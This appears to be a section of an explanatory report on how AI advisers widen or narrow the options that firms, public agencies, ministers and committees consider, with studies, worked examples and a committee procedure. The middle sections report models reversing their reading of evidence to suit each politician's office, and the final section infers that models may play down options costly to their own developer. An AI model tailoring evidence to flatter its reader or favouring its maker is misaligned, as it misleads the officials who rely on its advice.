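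A firm that gets a longer list of options from an AI adviser may be no better off if its competitors get the same list. Suppose five lawnmower makers can each pursue one of five strategies. Battery mowers would bring in $30 million a year in profit and each of the other four strategies would bring in $20 million, split equally among the firms that choose it. If each firm considers only one strategy and they all happen to differ, one earns $30 million and the others earn $20 million each. If an AI adviser instead shows every firm all five strategies and recommends battery mowers, and they all follow the advice, they earn $6 million each.

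Competition gives firms a reason to avoid choosing the same strategy. Any one of the five could earn $20 million by switching to another strategy if it knew what the others were planning. But the firms consult the adviser separately, so they may not discover the overlap until the mowers reach the shops. Customers might gain from the overlap, since five makers of battery mowers would probably compete on price.

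Industries also lose a chance to learn when all their firms try the same strategy. Suppose five firms would each have picked a different strategy with an independent 30 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵). If an AI adviser directs all five to a single strategy with a 50 percent chance, each firm is more likely to succeed, but the chance that any of them finds a strategy that works falls to 50 percent. No firm has a reason to refuse the advice, even though firms whose own strategies failed could have copied one that worked.

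As of 2026, there is no direct evidence that this has happened among real firms. No study appears to have compared competing companies' strategies before and after they began to consult AI. The proposals at Procter & Gamble became more alike, but they all came from one company. Neither the strategy simulations by Romasanta and colleagues nor the INSEAD student trial followed firms in a market.

Firms also imitated each other long before AI. Some managers in Nutt's study copied an admired organisation, and an AI adviser that suggested alternatives to them might have increased the number of strategies in their industry. Much may depend on what firms tell the adviser. Giesswein's executives got clichés when the researchers entered only the agenda, so companies that ask general questions are probably the most likely to end up with their competitors' strategy.

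## Evidence from public agencies

Rules often require public agencies to compare alternatives before they act, whereas a company's board can approve the only plan that management brings it. An AI adviser can help officials find good alternatives, but it can also help them write up ones that nobody intends to choose.

### Duties to consider alternatives

The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the likely effects before taking major actions that significantly affect the environment, such as a new dam or highway. The Federal Register's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) quotes the law's requirement that the statement also address "a reasonable range of alternatives", including the effects of taking no action. The alternatives must be feasible and meet the purpose of the proposal, but the agency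 doesn't have to choose the least harmful one.

For decades, agencies also followed detailed regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office. In 2020, the council made agencies limit the alternatives they considered, but it later reversed this change, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. It revoked all the regulations in February 2025 and confirmed this with a final rule in the Federal Register (2026). The duty in the law itself remains, but agencies now write their own procedures for meeting it.

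Congress has since passed a bill that would set one- and two-year deadlines for environmental reviews. The House voted 249 to 176 on 1 December 2026 to send it to President Trump (EconoTimes, *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote*, 2026). Tight deadlines would give staff another reason to ask an AI adviser for alternatives.

UK government departments must follow *The Green Book (2026)*, the government's guide to appraising proposals, when they plan significant public spending. Staff draw up a longlist of options that might achieve the objective. They drop any that would miss the objective or fail other tests, such as affordability, then compare the costs and benefits of about five in detail. The aim is to give ministers "genuine choices rather than a single pre-determined outcome".

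Three of the usual five options are versions of the same proposal: the preferred option, a more ambitious version and a less ambitious version. The other two are business as usual and "do minimum", which only just achieves the objective. Staff may add options of other kinds, but they don't have to.

The guide's example, a programme to build roads between cities, shows how narrow the resulting options can be. Staff list choices under five headings: which cities to link, what to build, who delivers it, how fast, and how to pay. These choices allow 576 combinations (4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4), not counting business as usual. After staff drop the weaker choices under each heading, 36 combinations remain (3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 1), all of which are road projects.

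The Green Book advises departments to state objectives as outcomes where they can, such as better connections between cities, so that a railway could count as an answer as well as a road. But it accepts "build a road" as an objective if a higher-level programme has already established the need for one. In that case, someone should have compared road with rail at the earlier stage, but the road team's 36 combinations don't show whether anyone did.

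### Token alternatives

A token alternative is an option that officials list to satisfy a rule, without seriously considering it. Suppose the hospital is a British public one that has already settled on vendor A's records system. A manager asks an AI adviser to fill in a Green Book shortlist, and gets this:

| Place on the shortlist | Option |
|---|---|
| Business as usual | Keep the old software |
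| Do minimum | Vendor A's basic package |
| Preferred option | Vendor A's standard package |
| More ambitious | The standard package plus a patient app |
| Less ambitious | The standard package in half the wards |

The list has the usual five options, but four are purchases from vendor A, and it includes neither clerks nor fewer forms. A reviewer who checks only that the shortlist is full would miss this.

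Officials could write token alternatives long before AI, but doing so took time. An official who spent three days describing an alternative might discover that it was better than the option they favoured. An AI adviser can write a plausible page on each alternative in a minute, so an agency can meet the requirement to consider alternatives without anyone having thought about them.

An AI adviser's speed can also help officials who want real alternatives. The Green Book warns that staff are often tempted to skip the longlist and go straight to detailed analysis, and a longlist from an AI adviser could easily be better than none. The guide also recommends workshops in which staff, stakeholders and experts develop options together and explain their judgements. These would make it harder to defend a list drawn up only for show.

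No published study seems to examine whether agencies use AI in either way. American environmental statements are public, so researchers could count the kinds of alternative in each one, before and after an agency adopted an AI adviser. This would be harder in Britain, where central government publishes few business cases and outsiders can rarely see which options officials appraised (University of Birmingham, *The Green Book 2026 Update*, 2026).

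### What officials ask chatbots for

The best evidence on how officials use chatbots comes from their own chat logs. *GovChat* used public records requests to collect 3,216 conversations, dated 2023 to 2026, from 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota. About 20 percent (651) were for policy analysis, 16 percent (508) for contracting and 10 percent (319) for public outreach. Officials also used chatbots for ordinary office work such as drafting emails.

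"Policy analysis" could mean asking a chatbot for ten ways to reduce homelessness or for a summary of a law. The 20 percent figure is therefore evidence that officials use chatbots for policy work, but it doesn't measure how often they ask for options.

In the study, 19 percent of the legal citations the chatbots generated were wrong. If errors were independent, a memo with five citations would have a 65 percent chance of containing at least one wrong citation (1 − 0.81⁵). The chatbots also misstated the law. Such mistakes can directly change the range of options. If a chatbot wrongly tells the hospital that the regulator still requires all its forms, staff will probably drop the option of scrapping them. If it wrongly says the forms are no longer required, an illegal option would stay on the list until a lawyer noticed.

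*GovChat* also found officials delegating value judgements to chatbots. An official who asks a chatbot which of two neighbourhoods should get a new park leaves it to decide what matters most, such as need, cost or fairness. The official may then never consider other ways of weighing these.

Some logs show officials using AI only after they had made a decision. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reports that an assistant to Bellingham mayor Kim Lund asked ChatGPT to write a letter supporting the Lummi Nation's application for a state grant. About half the sentences in the final letter fully or partly matched ChatGPT's. The mayor's office had already decided to support the application, so ChatGPT affected the wording of the letter but probably not the options the office considered.

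### Two ministers

Records of how ministers use chatbots are much rarer. *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* reports that there were only seven prompts, most of them simple. Kyle asked which podcasts to appear on and what "digital inclusion" means.

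One of Kyle's questions could have affected policy. He asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. A lack of skills would be a reason for training schemes, whereas poor products would be a reason to do nothing. There is no sign that Kyle based a policy on the answer, and he could have asked his officials the same question.

Journalists and researchers have struggled to get more. In April 2025, Kyle's department refused a request for its staff's chatbot records in a published reply, *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025).

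Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude. He gives the chatbot his unstructured thoughts and asks it to organise them and add two or three ideas. He then thinks about the answer and tries again, usually four or five times.

If Wildberger asks for two or three new ideas each time, he would see between 8 and 15 by the end. This may well lengthen his list of options. But the chatbot works from his description of the problem, so its ideas could all be variations on what he already had in mind. The chatbot could also remove an option when it organises his thoughts, by leaving out a half-formed idea that doesn't fit the structure. Wildberger's account includes no example of an idea he adopted or dropped.

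AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Germany and Switzerland, asked Wildberger's ministry for the prompts. The ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his capacity as minister. Both statements could be true if the ministry counts the sessions as private, but then the public could not request records of the chatbot use that matters most for his decisions.

AlgorithmWatch also describes a case in which a chatbot may have supplied the policy itself. After the Trump administration announced tariffs on many countries in April 2025, observers worked out the formula behind the rates and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch admits that nobody can prove the link, and the formula was simple enough that officials could have arrived at it without help.

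### Advice that suits the reader

Officials often tell a chatbot whom they are writing for, and some government guidance encourages this. AlgorithmWatch tested how such details affect the answer. In one test, the prompt came from an imaginary policy analyst who had to answer two emails about AI regulation. One was from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD, and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both asked which position the evidence most strongly supported.

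Esken's office received an answer from the model that the evidence favoured strong regulation, while Merz's office received one that the evidence favoured caution about sweeping regulation. The stated confidence was medium in both answers.

This shows that the model can reverse its interpretation of the evidence to suit the recipient, but not that the politician's name or party caused the reversal. The emails also expressed different worries, Esken's about large companies entrenching their power and Merz's about the cost of complying with rules. The prompt asked the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, who wanted help sharpening testimony. Swapping the names but not the worries would show how much the names matter. AlgorithmWatch describes its tests as small, and similar changes made no difference in some of them.

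If AI advisers make the evidence in real briefings always seem to support what each minister already wants, each minister would get a narrower list of options. A cabinet of ministers with different views would still have different options between them, so the effect would differ from homogenisation. The danger is that each minister would arrive with a briefing in which their own option appears to be the best supported.

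### Who is making the argument

AlgorithmWatch also asked models to rate the strength of an argument while changing only its supposed source. One model rated an argument for nuclear power 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to an economics institute at the university ETH Zurich, but 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's stated reason was that such a stance was "highly implausible" for the foundation.

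*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes the 26 test runs behind this finding, 15 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 11 with GPT-4o. In eight runs, the ratings did not change. In another, the effect was reversed, and the rating of an argument for loosening Germany's limit on public debt rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for defending the limit. The model's reasoning was that the argument must be strong to have persuaded him. Each run presented the same argument under several names in one conversation, so the earlier versions could also have affected the ratings.

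Loi then ran a larger study, with a plan registered in advance and a separate request for each rating. It collected 2,976 ratings from six systems. The clearest result came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which rated two arguments about American AI policy. The supposed sources were the anti-war group CODEPINK and College Republicans.

| Argument | From CODEPINK | From College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
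| National security | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The model seems to have marked down the national-security argument because CODEPINK, an anti-war group, would not normally make it. A general dislike of CODEPINK can't explain the ratings, because the civil-rights argument did just as well under its name. This kind of effect was very small for GPT-4o on every pair of sources Loi tested.

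The model's suspicion had some basis, since CODEPINK had not actually made the argument. Loi also argues that the source of a claim is useful evidence when the reader can't check the claim directly. But doubting who wrote an argument is different from finding the argument weak, and the models' explanations did not distinguish between the two.

An agency that screens proposals with an AI adviser could miss some of its most useful options. Suppose officials have the AI rate the proposals submitted to a public consultation and read only those that score above 0.6. A proposal from an environmental group that has come to support nuclear power might score too low, although both sides of the nuclear debate may be able to accept it. No official would read the proposal and correct the mistake. Even when people do read the proposals an AI has rejected, they tend to reject them too.

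Fact-checking would not reveal the problem either, because the answers to Esken and Merz could each contain only true statements. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Marsh criticises official guidance that tells staff to check a chatbot's output but does not tell them to look for what it omits.

### Different vendors, different readings

Agencies also choose which company's model to use, and this can affect what officials notice in a document. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models the same instructions for scoring AI policies. The models scored each policy from 0 to 100 on how far it dealt with each of five subjects: national security, safety, civil rights, competition and industrial policy.

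The models usually identified the same main subject for a policy but scored the other subjects differently. For the AI provisions of an American defence bill, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored national security at 38.75 and both competition and civil rights at zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 scored the same provisions at 43.75 for safety, and GPT-5.2 scored them at 46. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 classified the European Union's Digital Markets Act as almost entirely about competition. Both scored that subject at 100, while Gemini scored industrial policy at 2.5 and Grok scored it at zero.

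*When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026) compares how ChatGPT, Claude and Grok interpreted a Biden administration rule on which countries could buy access to the most powerful American AI. All three interpreted it as a national-security document. When given a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its provisions on cybersecurity, compliance and audits, while Grok still identified mainly export controls.

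An official who wanted to revise that rule could therefore get different kinds of options from different models. A model that accounts only for the export controls might suggest adding or removing countries, while one that also accounts for the audits could suggest allowing sales to more countries under stricter inspections. But Carvão and colleagues asked the models to score policies, not to suggest changes, so it is not known whether the models' suggestions would differ in this way.

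It is also unclear which reading is right. The researchers compared the commercial models with their own system, which uses embeddings to measure how similar a policy's text is to a description of each subject. That system gave the Digital Markets Act 50 for competition and 39 for industrial policy, and most of its scores on individual criteria fell between 40 and 65. Embeddings tend to produce scores in a narrow band, as the researchers acknowledge, so their system would make almost any policy look as if it covered several subjects. A model that gives zero for a minor subject may be leaving out something important or may be using the scale differently.

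The differences between the commercial models are better supported because they don't depend on that comparison. But the researchers tested only one way of asking, and they classify Kimi inconsistently, as a broad reader in the paper and as similar to Grok in the article. Updates could also change any model's behaviour, so an agency can't assume that a vendor's next version will identify the same things.

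If the differences between models last, two agencies that use different models may notice different problems in the same bill. A government that buys one model for every department would lose that advantage.

### Improving one draft

*Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a pilot in which researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, used a language model to draft a strategy to reduce violent crime. They also prompted the model to play several stakeholders with different concerns, who criticised the draft and suggested improvements. The model accepted the suggestions that improved the strategy overall, wrote a new draft and repeated the process.

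The final draft was more detailed and closer to the evidence than the one the model produced when the researchers simply asked for a strategy. But the method improves a single option, so the added detail doesn't necessarily widen the range of options. Suppose the first draft proposes more police patrols, one stakeholder asks for better street lighting, and another asks for a youth club. The model adds both requests, which improves the plan but still leaves the city with only one option.

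A model that accepts only improvements can also miss a better option. Suppose the stakeholders would give the patrol plan 60 out of 100, and the additions raise it to 70. A plan for counsellors to visit shooting victims in hospital starts at 50 because it has no details yet, but it would reach 80 if the model worked on it for as long. The model won't switch to the hospital plan, because doing so would at first lower the score. Starting the process separately from patrols, hospital visits and several other ideas would give the city developed options to compare.

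The pilot involved no real stakeholders, and no city had to choose a strategy. RAND calls it a very small-scale effort and suggests using the drafts only to start a discussion. A draft could help people who would otherwise start from a blank page, but they may spend the discussion editing it instead of proposing alternatives.

### Thousands of battle plans

The most striking figures on AI adding options come from the US Air Force, which ran a series of experiments in 2025 called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second, DASH-2, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build software to help crews choose a weapon system for destroying a given target.

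The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working without it. Two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is about three times as many plans, not 30 times, so the two figures probably measure different things.

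Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people, while the general said that its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", with subtle errors such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Both could be right, because people's plans often fail too. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the next experiment, DASH-3, 48 percent of the human plans were viable, compared with 97 percent for the best software. This comparison favors the software because it sets the best system against people in general, but the gap is large.

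With 300 options per problem, even a modest error rate produces many invalid ones. Henley mentions a case in which 70 percent of the software's recommendations were valid, though one adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, 90 of the 300 options would be invalid. If an officer needed one minute to check each option, checking them all would take five hours, which would undo the time saved by producing them in seconds. The crew would have to let software rank the options and look only at the top few, so they might consider no more options than before.

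The published results don't show how far the options differed, but the task suggests that many were similar. Five aircraft, six weapons and ten launch times make 300 combinations, all of them ways to destroy the same target, much as the Pentagon's four courses for Vietnam were all ways to escalate. Crews whose job is to match weapons to targets may need nothing more, and a close substitute is valuable when the first aircraft breaks down. But a longer list of such options doesn't give a commander more choice about whether to attack.

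In the final demonstrations, the Air Force compared crews with and without the software on speed, number of options and quality. The published accounts don't report whether the crews with software chose plans that the others would have missed. A future experiment could have each crew write its own plans first, then see the software's and choose from both. If crews often chose a plan unlike any of their own, the extra options would have changed the decision.

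## Procedures that keep the range of options wide

An institution can try to keep its range of options wide by changing when people consult an AI adviser, what they ask it, how many models they use or what they see on the screen. Researchers have tested all four changes, mostly with tasks involving stories, metaphors and product ideas, and apparently never with a committee making a real decision.

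### People first, then AI

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested whether the timing of AI help matters. They had 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, write metaphors for bad experiences, such as a boring class or a messy room, with a short explanation of each metaphor. Some people worked without AI. Others saw five complete suggestions from GPT-4o before writing, and could copy, change or ignore them. The rest wrote their own metaphors, and GPT-4o then suggested only the explanations.

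The table shows the average similarity between each metaphor and the centroid of the others on the same topic. Higher figures mean less diversity across users.

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggestions first | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Own metaphor first, then AI | 0.426 | 0.409 |

In Dong and Yakura's study, people who started from AI suggestions wrote more similar metaphors, while the metaphors of people who wrote first kept nearly all their diversity. But the design almost guaranteed that diversity would survive, because GPT-4o didn't change the metaphors of people who wrote first. When the researchers measured metaphors and explanations together, these people's answers were no more diverse than those that started from AI suggestions. Dong and Yakura think GPT-4o gave the explanations a common style without changing the ideas, which is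 plausible.

The experiment suggests that options keep their variety if people write them down and AI only adds detail. It doesn't show whether a doctor who has written "fewer forms" would still defend the idea after reading a polished AI proposal for dictation software. Dong and Yakura do cite work by Qin and colleagues in which people kept more original ideas if they thought alone before using a language model.

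Committee members would still have a reason to consult AI first. On 100-point scales, native speakers who started from AI suggestions scored about 5 points higher for novelty and surprise than those without AI, and about 3 points higher for aptness and explanation. As with the short stories, starting from AI suggestions helps the individual but reduces variety across the group, so a committee probably needs a rule about when members consult AI.

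An international agency could also let staff write options in their own language and translate them afterwards. Non-native speakers who used AI in their own language produced more diverse metaphors than other AI users. But they chose the language themselves, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

When AI does most of the work, the stage at which people step in also affects how varied the results are. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed each story through a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. GPT-4 Turbo did every task for some stories, people did every task for others, and for the rest people did one kind of task and GPT-4 Turbo did the others. The final stories scored 0.40 for diversity when people revised, 0.36 when they planned, 0.28 when they wrote the draft and 0.21 when they reviewed. Stories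 by AI alone scored about 0.19, and stories by people alone about 0.53.

Reviewing did almost nothing for diversity, because the AI that revised the story could ignore the comments. An AI adviser could likewise ignore staff comments on its list of options if it does the rewriting. Revising helped diversity most, but the comparison with planning is uneven because two people revised each story while only one planned it, and no AI step changed the wording after the last revision. A short human plan recovered about half of the lost diversity even though AI handled the next five steps, and raters found no significant loss of creativity.

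A committee can do the equivalent of planning by deciding what the options are and letting AI develop each one. Similarly, Terwiesch and colleagues got more diverse product ideas when people named problems and the model looked for several solutions to each. Giving the model varied, task-relevant starting points worked as well, so the variety of the starting points may matter more than who supplies them. When the model repeatedly refined its ideas without supervision, they converged on the same supposedly novel features, such as scents.

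### Better requests

Meincke and colleagues compared 35 prompts for generating ideas for student products. The prompt that produced the most varied ideas had GPT-4 work in steps, first listing 100 short titles, then making them bolder and more different, and finally describing them. The average similarity between ideas fell from 0.377 with a plain prompt to 0.255, close to the 0.243 for ideas written by students. The estimated pool of distinct ideas grew from about 3,700 to 4,700.

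These figures slightly overstate the method's effect, because the researchers discarded the roughly 15 percent of runs in which GPT-4 decided its ideas were bold enough and skipped the second step. Anyone using such a prompt should check that the list changed between steps. Telling GPT-4 to think like Steve Jobs barely helped (0.368), and giving it a *Harvard Business Review* article on brainstorming made its ideas slightly more alike (0.387). The researchers did not test whether the more varied ideas were good.

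Another method is to ask a model for several answers and the probability of each. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models for five answers at a time, sometimes only answers with a probability below 10 percent. The resulting poems, stories and jokes were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when they asked directly for one answer at a time.

A committee would ask for a list of options anyway, and asking for probabilities as well may not add anything. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared listing answers with probabilities to just asking for all the answers, using simple questions. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 84 percent with probabilities and 90 percent without. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities.

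In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that a plain request for a list often beat every earlier method they tried. The advantage shrank for long texts such as stories, because a model can't fit many of them into one reply.

Choosing at random in stages improved on asking the model for a single list. Suppose a hospital wants fewer patients to miss appointments. The model first lists what the hospital could change, such as the reminder, the time, the place or the need for an appointment at all. A random number generator picks the place. The model then lists ways to change the place, the generator picks a van that visits villages, and the model goes on to the next choice. Each pick leads to possibilities that might never have appeared in a single list.

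Geng and colleagues measured the diversity of the answers with the Vendi score, which can be read as the number of completely different answers that would be equally diverse. They counted only answers that a language model judged to be of acceptable quality. For 128 answers to open-ended questions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10.6 with the dice. It scored 5.3 when it had to choose randomly from its lists itself, because it favoured options near the middle.

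Rolling dice to pick from a list of things to change is most useful when many people each want one answer. If two hospitals rolled separately, they would probably get different suggestions from the same model. A committee that can read the whole list has less need to pick at random.

Users can also raise a model's temperature setting, which makes unlikely words more likely. In the earlier example of a model that favours dictation software, doubling the temperature replaces the probabilities with their square roots, rescaled to add up to one. The chance that the model suggests dictation software falls from 60 to 38 percent, and the chance that two hospitals get the same suggestion falls from 40 to 24 percent.

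But raising the temperature affects every word, so nonsense becomes more likely too. In Dong and Yakura's study, about one in seven of GPT-4o mini's words was gibberish at a temperature of 2. Moderate increases are safer, and Azad and Baten found that the highest temperature they tried gave more diversity than the lowest in all nine combinations of model and task. Many users can't change the temperature, since it is fixed during reasoning in the Claude and GPT models that Geng and colleagues tested.

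### More models and invented people

Knowledge at Wharton quotes Lennart Meincke's advice to try five models. The creativity tests and the student products gave mixed evidence on whether rival models bring different ideas. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) tested teams of models that took turns adding to a list of scientific ideas and could see what the others had written. A team of the five highest-scoring models beat any single model, but a team made up of the best model from each of five vendors scored below the strongest model working alone. The scores measured creativity rather than range, but they suggest that adding a weaker model for variety can lower the quality of the ideas.

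Adding people may help more than adding a second model. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), people made more unique guesses in a search task when Gemini 2.5 agents joined their group. Combining Gemini with GPT-5.1 also helped, but the groups that combined the two models performed worse overall than groups of people and AI.

An easier option is to have a model imitate different people. Dong and Yakura tried this by giving three models the age, education, politics and native language of each writer in their study. Every simulated set of metaphors was less diverse than every human set, including the one from people who had started from AI suggestions. The most diverse simulated set, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had 75 percent of the diversity of the unaided writers' set. Having the models write in the personas' native languages increased diversity, but not to the human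 level.

Azad and Baten got better results from personas with 32 combinations of personality traits, which increased diversity in eight of nine model-task pairs. For smartphone slogans, the personas raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 67 to 96 percent of human diversity and GPT-5.4 from 18 to 93 percent. A six-word slogan leaves people little room to differ, so human diversity may be easier to match on this task. Personality traits may also change a model's answers more than demographic facts do.

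The title of Dong and Yakura's paper claims more than their evidence supports, because they did not try stepwise prompts or dice. Asking a model to imitate an elderly patient without a car may well remind the hospital that some people can't get there. The receptionist hears every week that the last bus leaves before the afternoon clinic ends, but the model won't have this information unless somebody provides it.

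### Showing people which ideas are common

A person who asks a chatbot for an idea can't see how often it gives the same one to others. Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, built a tool that shows this. It sends a model the same question 12 times and plots the answers on a map that highlights the most common ones. Users can then move a slider to have the model write answers further from those.

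At the strong setting, answers were 85 to 167 percent further from the centre of the common answers than ordinary answers were, depending on the task. They also used 43 to 95 percent fewer stock phrases. Their relevance to the question fell from 0.56 with the slider at zero to 0.48. Khan and Wester acknowledge that some of the extra distance may be a change of wording. The slider needs access to a model's internal probabilities, so it wouldn't work with an ordinary commercial chatbot.

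Sixteen people rated sample answers and found those from the strong setting more useful and coherent than ordinary ones. But when they first saw the map, only four understood that the yellow zone marked common answers, and six thought it marked the best ones. A committee that made this mistake would use the map to choose the most conventional option. A plain label, such as "the model often suggests this", might prevent the mistake.

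The participants did not write anything with the tool, so the study can't show whether seeing the common ideas leads people to better or more varied ones. A committee could try a crude version of the tool by asking the same question in a dozen new chats and noting which options recur. Other hospitals are probably getting those options too, though that doesn't necessarily make them bad.

### A procedure for a committee

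The more promising remedies can be combined into a short procedure. The chair first states the result the committee wants, so that the discussion isn't framed around anyone's favourite solution.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Members spend 15 minutes writing options alone, without AI | Experiments on brainstorming, metaphors and stories |
| One member gives an AI adviser the combined list and asks for options that differ in kind | Experiments on prompts for products and stories, but not on committees' lists |
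| Two members group the duplicates | Inferred |
| The secretary records who or what proposed each option, who removed it and why | Inferred |

If the hospital's committee on missed appointments had simply asked a chatbot for ideas, it might have got four options, all of them reminders: text messages, app notifications, automated phone calls, and extra reminders for patients whom software flags as forgetful. The next table shows what the procedure might produce instead. Both lists are invented to illustrate the steps, so they are not evidence that the steps work.

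| Option | Proposed by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders by text, app or phone | IT head, clinic manager, AI | Considered, after merging three entries |
| Evening clinics | Nurse | Considered |
| Volunteer drivers | Receptionist | Considered |
| Phone consultations | AI | Considered |
| Follow-up visits only if the patient asks | AI | Considered |
| Book more patients than a clinic can see | Finance director | Removed by the nurse: long waits when everyone turns up |
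| Fines | Clinic manager | Removed by the finance director: against hospital rules |
| Prize draw for patients who attend | AI | Removed by the whole committee: nobody would choose it |

The request to the AI can follow the stepwise prompt. The member asks what the listed options have in common, then asks for five options that lack that feature, and then for a sentence on each. If every listed option assumes that patients must come to the hospital, for example, phone consultations are an obvious omission. Adding more prompting techniques probably isn't worth the trouble. Deng and colleagues conclude that combining remedies for the same cause of repetition adds cost without adding diversity, while remedies for different causes may complement each other.

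People should group the options themselves, or at least check the groups, because software can mistake similar wording for similar ideas. A practical test is whether one fact would rule out both options. Text reminders and app notifications belong together because both fail if patients ignore messages. Evening clinics could still work in that case, so they belong in a different group.

The record lets people see patterns across meetings, such as a committee that always drops the nurses' proposals or never drops the AI's. If an option is dropped because an AI summary left it out, the record should give that as the reason. Junior staff may propose less if the record names them, so the secretary could withhold the names until after the vote.

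For five members, the procedure takes about 75 minutes of staff time for writing individually, 15 for consulting the AI, 40 for grouping the options and 150 for a half-hour meeting to cut the list. The total is 4 hours and 40 minutes, slightly less than the five hours of staff time the same people would spend in a one-hour brainstorming session. Examining the options takes far longer. If it takes two days to work out the cost of each, five options take ten days, compared with two for a single reminder scheme. That is too long for a small or urgent decision, though a committee could start by spending an hour on a rough estimate for each option and then examine only two or three in full.

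AI also makes it easy to pad a list with weak options. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) treats variety as meaningful only if it adds valid and useful answers, and the earlier model of option values shows why. If a committee has four independent options, adding a fifth that is equally good on average raises the expected value of the best option by 0.13 standard deviations. If the fifth is one standard deviation worse on average, the gain is only about 0.02 standard deviations, and staff still have to examine it.

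One safeguard is to keep an AI's suggestion only if at least one member can say when they would choose it. Nobody could do this for the prize draw, but the nurse would choose phone consultations if most of the missed appointments were short follow-ups, which the hospital can check in its records. Asking members when they would choose an option is safer than asking whether they support it, because the best option may be one that nobody favours at the start.

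## Decisions about advanced AI

The company behind the hospital's AI adviser has little at stake when the hospital scraps a form, but much more when a legislature decides whether AI developers must pay for the harm their models do. The legislature may well be consulting a model from one of those developers. Decisions about the most advanced AI differ from most others in three more ways.

| Difference | Evidence | Inference |
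|---|---|---|
| The decision affects the companies that make AI advisers | Some models discuss their own developer more favourably than other companies | These models may omit or play down options that would cost the developer money |
| Developers and regulators may consult the same few models | Officials, including ministers, use commercial chatbots, and developers' staff use their own models | Both sides may overlook the same risk or the same option |
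| Precedents are scarce | Governments have little experience of controlling advanced models | An AI adviser will rely on analogies, which frame the problem |
| Some choices are hard to reverse | Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies of it | Leaving an option off the list can do lasting harm |

An AI adviser that compares an advanced model to a new medicine will probably suggest testing it before release. One that compares it to ordinary software will probably suggest fixing faults after release, and one that compares it to nuclear weapons will probably suggest a treaty. These are inferences, since nobody seems to have tested how analogies affect AI advice on this subject.

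A calculation with invented numbers shows why a missing option matters more when a choice can't be undone. Suppose a new model has a 90 percent chance of being safe. Releasing it brings benefits worth 10 if it is safe and does damage worth 50 if it isn't. Release is worth 4 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50) and a ban is worth nothing, so a government with only these two options would allow release. Now suppose someone adds a third option, a year of testing that reliably shows whether the model is safe, and the delay reduces the benefits from 10 to 8. That option is worth 7.2 on average (0.9 × 8). Immediate release becomes the best choice again if the delay reduces the benefits by more than about 5.6.

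### Options argued for in 2026

In 2026 people argued publicly for at least seven approaches to the most advanced models.

| Option | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Transparency duties | Developers must report test results, incidents and safety plans |
| Licensed evaluators | Only organisations with a government licence may carry out official tests of models |
| Power to block a model | The government can stop a developer from releasing or using a dangerous model |
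| Liability | People harmed by a model can make its developer pay |
| Court-ordered halt | A judge orders companies to stop developing more advanced models |
| International agreement | Several countries accept the same limits and check that the others keep to them |
| No new rules | Governments rely on existing law and companies' own policies |

A government can combine any of the first six, which gives 63 possible packages. "Do both" is therefore often a sensible answer here.

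Even this list leaves out proposals from the same autumn. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September for the industry to slow down, which companies could do without a government order. Congress could also, without passing a new law, subpoena Anthropic to find out what the company knows about the speed of its own research, a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Mowshowitz (2026) backs in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

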